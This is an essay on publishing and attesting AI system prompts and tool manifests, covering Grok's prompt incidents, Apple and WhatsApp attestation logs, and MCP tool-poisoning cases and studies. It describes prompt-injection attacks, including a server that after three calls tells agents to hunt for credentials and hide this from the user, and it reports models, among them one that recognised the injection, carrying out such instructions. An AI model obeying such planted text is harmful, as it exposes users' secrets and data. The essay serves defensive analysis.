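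xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the X version's prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement, which called the change unauthorized and a violation of its policies.

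Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks on edits and a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change, and posted the first ones within days.

The published prompts soon turned out to be incomplete. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. Two days later Willison searched the repository for the cause and picked out an instruction that responses "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI then tested different versions of the instructions and blamed other lines, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line didn't appear in the history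 of the published prompts.

Willison criticized xAI for updating the repository by hand and suggested updating it automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. It's plausible that xAI forgot an update, but nobody outside the company could distinguish that from a deliberate omission. The prompt may also not fully explain the model's behavior. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who pointed out that a small change to the prompt doesn't push other companies' models into racism. Even a perfect record of prompts wouldn't show changes to the model itself.

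The repository was more useful a week later, when xAI announced two fixes on 15 July and published the new wording. xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. It also told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction.

As of May 2026, the repository had prompts for the main chat assistant and several other features, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. The repository's description mentions only the chat assistant and the bot on X. Grok also has personas, such as a therapist and a character instructed to convince users that conspiracy theories are true. The prompts for these personas became public because Grok's website exposed them, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*.

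### What Anthropic publishes, and what it leaves out

Anthropic started publishing system prompts earlier. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) describes the first batch, which covered three Claude models. Each prompt was dated, and Anthropic promised to add later changes.

Anthropic acknowledges on its current page, *System prompts*, that it doesn't publish all of its instructions. For current models, the page gives one version of the core prompt, which Anthropic uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions it uses in other chats, including all chats with web search turned on. Readers therefore can't see the full instructions for a chat in which Claude can search the web, even though instructions about tools matter most when a model can act. The published prompts also don't apply to the Claude API, which other companies use to build products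 on the model.

In March 2026, the same Anthropic page didn't mention any unpublished versions. Someone reading it today can't tell when the wording changed or whether those versions already existed in March.

When developers don't publish their system prompts, people try to extract them from the models. *System Prompts Leaks* is an unofficial collection of extracted prompts for products from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and some of the prompts include instructions for using tools. But a model can omit or invent parts of its prompt, so an extracted prompt is weak evidence of what the developer wrote.

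In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, then xAI's most expensive version, had refused to show its prompt, citing instructions that forbade it. Willison first took this as a deliberate restriction, but then learned that it might be a display bug, or that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. He concluded that it was impossible to know which explanation was right.

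### Why a Git repository isn't a transparency log

xAI's repository uses Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. Git identifies each saved version by a digest that depends on the files and on the version before it, so the history forms a hash chain. But the owner can replace the whole history with an edited one, and only someone who had kept an old copy would notice. The owner doesn't have to sign checkpoints either, so that person might struggle to prove that the old copy was genuine.

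A company that runs its own website can also show different pages to different visitors. This would be harder for xAI because GitHub delivers the files, but readers then have to trust GitHub.

A proper log with witnesses would solve these problems, but it would not have revealed the mismatch in July, because xAI was running text that it hadn't published. Readers would also need a way to check that the service they were using ran the published text.

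### Tying a log to a running service

Some processors can provide part of that link through hardware attestation. As a server starts, the chip computes a digest of the software and signs it with a key built into the hardware. Before a phone sends any data, it checks the signature and looks for the digest in a public log. If the digest isn't there, the phone sends nothing, so an operator that switches to unlogged software gets no requests from its users.

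Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's own device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

1. Apple adds digests of all the code in a new release to an append-only log. It publishes the software itself within 90 days.
2. A server attests to the software it is running.
3. The user's device checks that the attested digests match a release in the log.
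4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can read it.

In this design, the log covers the code that processes a request but not the prompt. The user's device puts the request together, including the prompt and the choice of model. Researchers could look for the instructions in the device's software, but that takes a lot of work because Apple publishes only some of the source code.

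In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the software on the device and found that it follows Apple's published protocol, but the servers didn't always behave as documented. For example, Apple's published source code checks the signature on one of the tokens that authorize a request, yet the servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros. The servers also accepted supposedly single-use tokens several times. Attestation identifies the software that is running, but someone still has to work out what that software does and which of its checks are switched on.

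The prompt may no longer come only from the device. According to ConductAtlas, Apple's security guide now has chapters on agents that coordinate tools on the servers. These agents need instructions, which Apple could supply from the server side. The guide's contents list includes settings and other material that Apple can send to running servers, but it has no entry for prompts, so the list doesn't show whether the log covers them.

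When Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, it relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and left deeper independent verification for later.

### How WhatsApp checks a prompt's digest

WhatsApp's Private Processing does cover prompts. It lets an AI model on Meta's servers summarize a user's messages or suggest replies without Meta being able to read them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, lists system prompts among the items whose digests it must log. The process works roughly as follows:

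1. Meta sends the prompt's digest to Cloudflare, which signs it with a timestamp and a number that goes up with every signature.
2. The server runs inside a virtual machine that AMD's hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. It loads the prompt only after checking it against Cloudflare's signature.
3. The AMD chip signs a report that covers the server's software and the evidence for everything it has loaded, including the prompt.
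4. The phone checks the signatures from AMD and Cloudflare, and makes sure that none of the items has expired or been revoked.
5. If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts the messages so that only that virtual machine can read them.

If xAI had used such a system in July 2025, it could not have run a prompt without first logging its digest. Outsiders would have known that the prompt had changed, and when.

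Meta lets eligible researchers inspect its programs but treats its models and system prompts as private. At Meta's request, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues reviewed its summary feature for the security company NCC Group in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (2025). They read the prompts and found them suitable for their tasks. Other outsiders could see the prompts only under a nondisclosure agreement.

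The prompts for writing summaries were templates with one placeholder, which the service filled with the user's messages. Logging the template makes sense because the completed prompt would have a different digest for every request. In 2024, for instance, Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location.

Bakos Lang and colleagues considered whether Meta could insert extra instructions into the gap, for example to make the model produce a link that leaked the conversation when clicked. They ruled this out because the program that fills the gap is also part of the attestation, so any change to it would show. That argument is sound for the program, which researchers can inspect, but weaker for the template, because a hostile new template would appear in the log only as another digest.

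### How much users have to trust Cloudflare

Meta's first public description, *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), called Cloudflare's record a "third-party ledger". Bakos Lang and colleagues objected to similar language in Meta's design documents, which referred to inclusion proofs although the system didn't seem to use a Merkle tree. Meta now acknowledges in a footnote to its white paper that the record is a simple log without a Merkle tree, but still writes in a later table that the phone checks an "inclusion proof", when it actually checks Cloudflare's signature.

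Cloudflare could sign a digest for Meta and leave it out of the public record, as can happen with an SCT. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not WhatsApp's users, so the users depend on Cloudflare's concern for its reputation.

Users have some protection against a prompt meant for one person. Requests go through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the user's internet address from Meta, and Meta chooses a server without knowing who is asking. Sending one victim to a server with a special prompt would therefore be hard without Fastly's help. But a prompt sent to everyone could still contain an instruction that takes effect only when a certain name appears in the messages.

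WhatsApp can also produce a report of a user's requests that includes the attestations and Cloudflare's signatures. Two users could compare their reports to see whether the servers that handled their requests had loaded the same material. The reports are off by default, so most people will never have one.

Outside reviewers also have a harder time finding hidden functions when they can't rebuild a program from source and get an identical file, because they have to work from the finished program. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports that nobody could rebuild the virtual machine's image this way. Such rebuilds are possible for Go's toolchain.

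### Should prompts stay secret?

Companies have commercial reasons to keep prompts private. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* calls them the "secret sauce" of AI products, and developers usually guard them closely. A competitor could copy a prompt that took months to refine. Some prompts also describe safeguards. One WhatsApp prompt contains instructions for a second model to check whether a summary meets Meta's standards, and publishing it might help people write messages that get past the check.

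Developers may also want to test several prompts at once on different groups of users. Publishing every version would reveal the experiment and could influence the results.

I think the commercial argument for keeping prompts secret is weaker than it looks. Competitors can already try to extract prompts, and the unofficial collections suggest that such attempts often succeed. Secrecy does more to keep ordinary users from getting a reliable copy than it does to stop competitors. Willison argues that published prompts also serve as documentation, and that he needs this transparency before he builds software on a model. The concern about safeguards is more serious, but it applies to particular passages and doesn't justify hiding a whole prompt.

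Logging only a digest, as Meta does, keeps the text private but commits the developer to it. If something goes wrong and the developer later releases the prompt, anyone can compute its digest and check that the service used this text. When xAI explained the July incident, people had to take the company's word for it. A digest could also confirm a leaked prompt if the leaked copy was exact.

This works less well if a service runs many prompts at once, because users might see several valid digests and have no way to tell an ordinary experiment from a prompt that somebody altered to harm them.

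An outside reviewer could read a developer's instructions on the public's behalf. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) distinguishes three levels of openness, depending on whether the company's own staff, an outside firm or the wider community reviews a system. At each level, logs let users check what the reviewers have vouched for. An outside firm could in principle approve each new prompt this way without publishing it, though a developer that changes its prompts often would need frequent reviews.

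Bakos Lang and colleagues also suggest that Meta deposit its private prompts and models with a third party. If anyone later raised concerns, an investigator could compare the deposited copy with the logged digest to establish what the server had been running. Meta's white paper describes keeping the private items "internally" and mentions no such deposit.

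## Which known attacks would have left a trace in a log?

A public log of tool manifests would have helped in only one of four documented cases involving MCP servers, and only if clients had refused unlogged text. The unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt also changed model-facing text, but clients never receive that text.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server whose tool descriptions turn hostile after a few calls. Koi, a security company, found that an email tool called postmark-mcp had started copying messages to the tool's developer. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that the coding agent Cursor would run a command that had changed since the user approved it. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analyzes malicious packages that install a hostile MCP server.

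| Case | What changed | Did a tool description change? | Would a log of manifests show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadbugz (August 2026) | The text the server sent | Yes, after three tool calls | Yes, if clients refused unlogged text |
| postmark-mcp (September 2025) | One line of the server's code | Apparently not | No |
| Cursor flaw (July 2025) | A command in a settings file | No | No |
| SANDWORM_MODE (February 2026) | Nothing; the server was malicious from the start | No | At most as a first entry |

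This mix is less surprising given how many forms a rug pull can take. *MCP-38* lists five common examples, and only swapping a description necessarily changes the text. An operator can also redirect the server to another address, put a backdoor in its code or update a dependency to a malicious version without changing a description. The fifth example, a gradual drift in behavior, may or may not change the text.

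### A description that changed after three calls

Deadbugz is the known case closest to a real rug pull of a tool description. In April 2026 the security vendor PolicyLayer looked for a confirmed rug pull with named victims and found none. Fogel doesn't name any victims either.

On 10 August 2026, somebody opened 23 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files) on unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added a remote MCP server called productivity-suite to each project's settings. Four others pointed to a hidden program on the user's computer. When Fogel's company, Pillar Security, reviewed the pull requests, no project had merged any of them through GitHub's usual process.

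The server offered two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarizing it. It also counted each client's tool calls. After the third call, its replies included instructions for the agent to look for credentials and hide the search from the user. A reviewer who made one or two test calls would have seen only harmless text.

Pinning, a kind of check Fogel recommends, would have caught a changed tool description. Checking the program, as ToolHive does by comparing image digests, would have missed the change because the program contained both versions of the text from the start and was never modified.

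A log of tool manifests would have covered only part of the attack. The server's source code changes the replies to two requests, `tools/list` and `prompts/get`, the latter of which fetches ready-made prompts. In the live-server test that Fogel illustrates, the hostile text arrived through `prompts/get`. A complete log would also have to include those prompts.

### When a server gives different callers different lists

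productivity-suite counted calls separately for each client, so two people could receive different tool lists at the same time. The log can still show everyone the same entries, so this isn't a split view.

Suppose the operator of `get_weather` logs a harmless manifest but sends Alice a hostile one. Everyone sees the same log history, so Alice and Bob will find no difference if they compare checkpoints, and every honest witness will sign.

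The log protects Alice only if her client refuses any manifest that comes without a valid inclusion proof. If her client accepts manifests without one, an attacker can send her a malicious description while the log contains only a harmless one.

A server could also send the harmless list to a log that fetches manifests itself, as Go's log does with modules. In the Deadbugz case, such a log would have recorded two harmless text tools unless it had first made three calls.

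It would also have trouble finding the servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026, including Certificate Transparency logs, and confirmed about 640 active servers. A May snapshot from Censys, which scans the internet, had shown more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints.

Different callers can legitimately see different tool lists, since MCP lets a server base its list on each caller's permissions. If the log had a separate entry for each tool, a caller with access to only a few tools could still find each of those tools in the log.

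### Changes behind an unchanged description

Postmark-mcp was an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. According to Koi, the package's developer copied the code from Postmark's own project and published it under the same name. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer. Koi writes that "Nothing else changes" in that version, so the tool descriptions presumably stayed the same.

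Neither pinning nor a public log of manifests would have shown the change, and a long, clean history in the log might even have reassured users.

A record of the code would have been more useful. The update had its own version number on npm, so anyone could have compared it with the previous version. Koi's software flagged it for suspicious changes in behavior. Signed attestations could also have shown that the package didn't come from Postmark's repository, but few npm users check them.

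The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them. Copies already installed kept working and sending out emails. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, identified 1.0.16 as the first malicious version on 26 September, nine days after its release. A permanent log of package digests would have let people confirm later which copy they had, but not what the code did.

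It's unclear how many people the package harmed. Koi, which sells a product that blocks malicious packages, estimates that about 300 organizations used it. Koi admits that it is guessing, and its estimate assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

Fogel mentions a case similar to postmark-mcp, in which another MCP package began as a working command tool and gained backdoors in a later update.

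In the Cursor case, the attacker changed a command that the computer runs, not text for the model. A project's settings file can list MCP servers, each with a name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve each server once, but tied the approval only to the server's name. Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point got approval for a harmless command, then replaced it under the same name. Cursor ran the new command without asking each time the user opened the project. They demonstrated the flaw but didn't report any attacks on real users.

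They reported the flaw to Cursor's developers on 16 July 2025, and an update on 29 July fixed it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists versions up to 1.2.4 as vulnerable. Cursor now asks for approval again even if someone adds a single space to the settings, which has the same effect as pinning the command.

If the attacker made the change in a shared project, Git would already have recorded it, but that record wouldn't have protected anyone because Cursor never compared the new command with the approved one. Checking tool descriptions wouldn't have helped either. Herkos is a program that compares descriptions with a saved copy, and its own *Rug-pull after approval* acknowledges that it would miss this swap.

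### Hostile first versions and hostile replies

The packages in SANDWORM_MODE had names similar to those of popular packages such as claude-code. They stole credentials, installed a malicious MCP server and registered it in coding assistants such as Cursor. The server had no earlier, benign version, so a log would have held nothing to compare it with. Malware already running on a person's computer could probably also turn off the client's log check.

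A log could also store a malicious skill's instructions, but if they are hostile in the first version, there will be no change to trigger an alert. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (2026) acknowledges that the company's change detector accepts the first copy it receives as the baseline, as a pin does. A public log at least keeps that copy where other people can read it.

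Hostile instructions can also arrive in a tool's replies, outside the manifest. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools whose descriptions looked harmless but whose replies were designed to take control of the agent. It used 95 everyday tasks in an environment with 70 MCP servers and 527 tools. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully achieved the attacker's goal, such as leaking private data or altering files.

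The attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time on GLM-4.6, the model Li and colleagues had used to refine them. Without further refinement, they succeeded an average of 24.5% of the time on four other models. The agents still called the malicious tool in 63.6% of those trials, so the descriptions were effective at getting agents to call it. A log would have recorded those descriptions but not the tool's hostile replies.

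### How often does a hostile description work?

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. It combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 frameworks for building agents. One framework, OpenAI's plain interface, was the baseline. Each agent connected to a malicious server and to an honest one with five working tools. The tools really ran, and a separate server recorded any contact from the agent and any planted secret it leaked.

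The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of all tests, but theft was confirmed in only about 3%. In 64.9% of the successful attacks, the evidence was that the agent had called the attacker's tool. In 23.0%, the agent contacted the attacker's address, and in 12.1%, the planted secret arrived there.

Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% of the time against Amazon Nova Pro. Eight of 530 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection but still carried it out.

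The framework mattered much less. The attack succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time on nine frameworks. None of the frameworks had a defense designed for this attack, but two had lower rates because of features built for other purposes. Pydantic AI, for example, rejects tools with duplicate names. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

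Silent changes to descriptions are therefore much more dangerous for some users than for others. A company that uses a highly resistant model has less to gain from a log, although even a 1.5% success rate could be harmful for an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day. The 45 scenarios also included hostile replies and other attacks that don't involve descriptions, so the overall rate doesn't measure rug pulls alone.

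### Can a scanner tell which descriptions are hostile?

Security scanners produce far too many false alarms for people to rely on their verdicts. The main evidence comes from Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, who built MCPZoo, the largest collection of MCP servers that researchers can run and test. Many published servers don't start without repairs, so Chen and colleagues used a team of AI agents to get them working:

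1. The agents worked out what software each server needed.
2. They built the server, diagnosed any errors and tried again until it ran.
3. The researchers confirmed that it worked by exchanging real MCP messages with it.

This gave them 64,611 different servers, of which more than 37,288 ran well enough for live analysis. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky. When people checked a sample of the alerts, fewer than half were correct. The scanners' results also conflicted. The alerts cover more than descriptions, so they don't directly show how well a scanner would work on a log of manifests.

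Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scanner that checks descriptions against fixed text patterns. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Because hostile descriptions seem to be very rare, most flags at that error rate would be false. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a study that found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions among 67,057. If the scanner read one description from each of all 67,057 servers, it would flag about 4,800 harmless descriptions and at most 18 suspicious ones.

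Northecho scanned 1,139 servers and flagged seven. It checked those seven by hand and did not confirm tool poisoning in any of them. Two were security tools whose descriptions quoted a phrase that attackers use.

Scanners miss attacks too. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers covering twelve kinds of attack, and Invariant Labs' scanner detected only four of the servers. Many of them probably had harmless descriptions, which would leave little for a scanner that looks mainly at text to find. Workloft reports catching all 20 attacks in its test, with no false alarms on 42 real tools. But the company planted the attacks itself and warns that a hostile instruction in plain language could still get through.

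Language models might work better than text patterns for identifying poisoned descriptions. Opus 4.8's refusals show that it can recognize many of them, and even Sonnet 5, which carried out attacks it had identified, might be useful for reviewing descriptions if it had no tools to misuse. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test the models in this role, so it's unclear how many harmless descriptions the models would flag.

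There could also be more text than the official registry suggests. Schipper tracks 74,101 servers and counted an average of 3,657 new releases a day in the month to 6 September 2026. Most releases probably don't change a tool's description, but somebody has to check which ones do. The 515 servers in *MCPEvol-Bench* had 9,273 past versions, an average of 18 each.

Schipper also notes that scanners' dashboards usually show the same green mark for a server that passed a check and one that nobody checked. A log could mislead people in the same way, because an unread entry looks like one that somebody has read and found harmless.

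### Does a record help after an attack?

Defenders of public logs can reply that even if nobody catches an attack in time, a record could help investigators, deter attackers and let people find old attacks. The four cases support some of these claims.

A public log would have helped investigators of Deadbugz. Fogel tells affected users to preserve their client's logs and look for tool descriptions that changed, but some clients may not have kept that information. If clients had required every description to be in a public log, investigators could have found the hostile text and its date there. They would still have needed a record of what the agent did, and *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that MCP doesn't require anyone to keep one.

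The argument that a log would deter attackers looks weaker. The person behind Deadbugz published the server's source code, including the three-call trigger, from the same GitHub account that opened the pull requests, and that account linked to a profile on X. According to Koi, postmark-mcp's developer used a real name. A permanent public record probably wouldn't have stopped either of them. It might still deter more cautious people, but the attacks it prevented wouldn't appear among the known cases.

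A better argument for logs is that they help people detect attacks later. Pillar Security didn't need a log to publish its report on Deadbugz two days after the pull requests appeared, but the attacker had advertised the server in public. A hostile description sent to a few private customers could stay hidden for much longer. If it were in a log, people could search the old entries once they knew what to look for, or scan them again with a better model. For postmark-mcp, the same search would have found only ordinary descriptions of an email tool.
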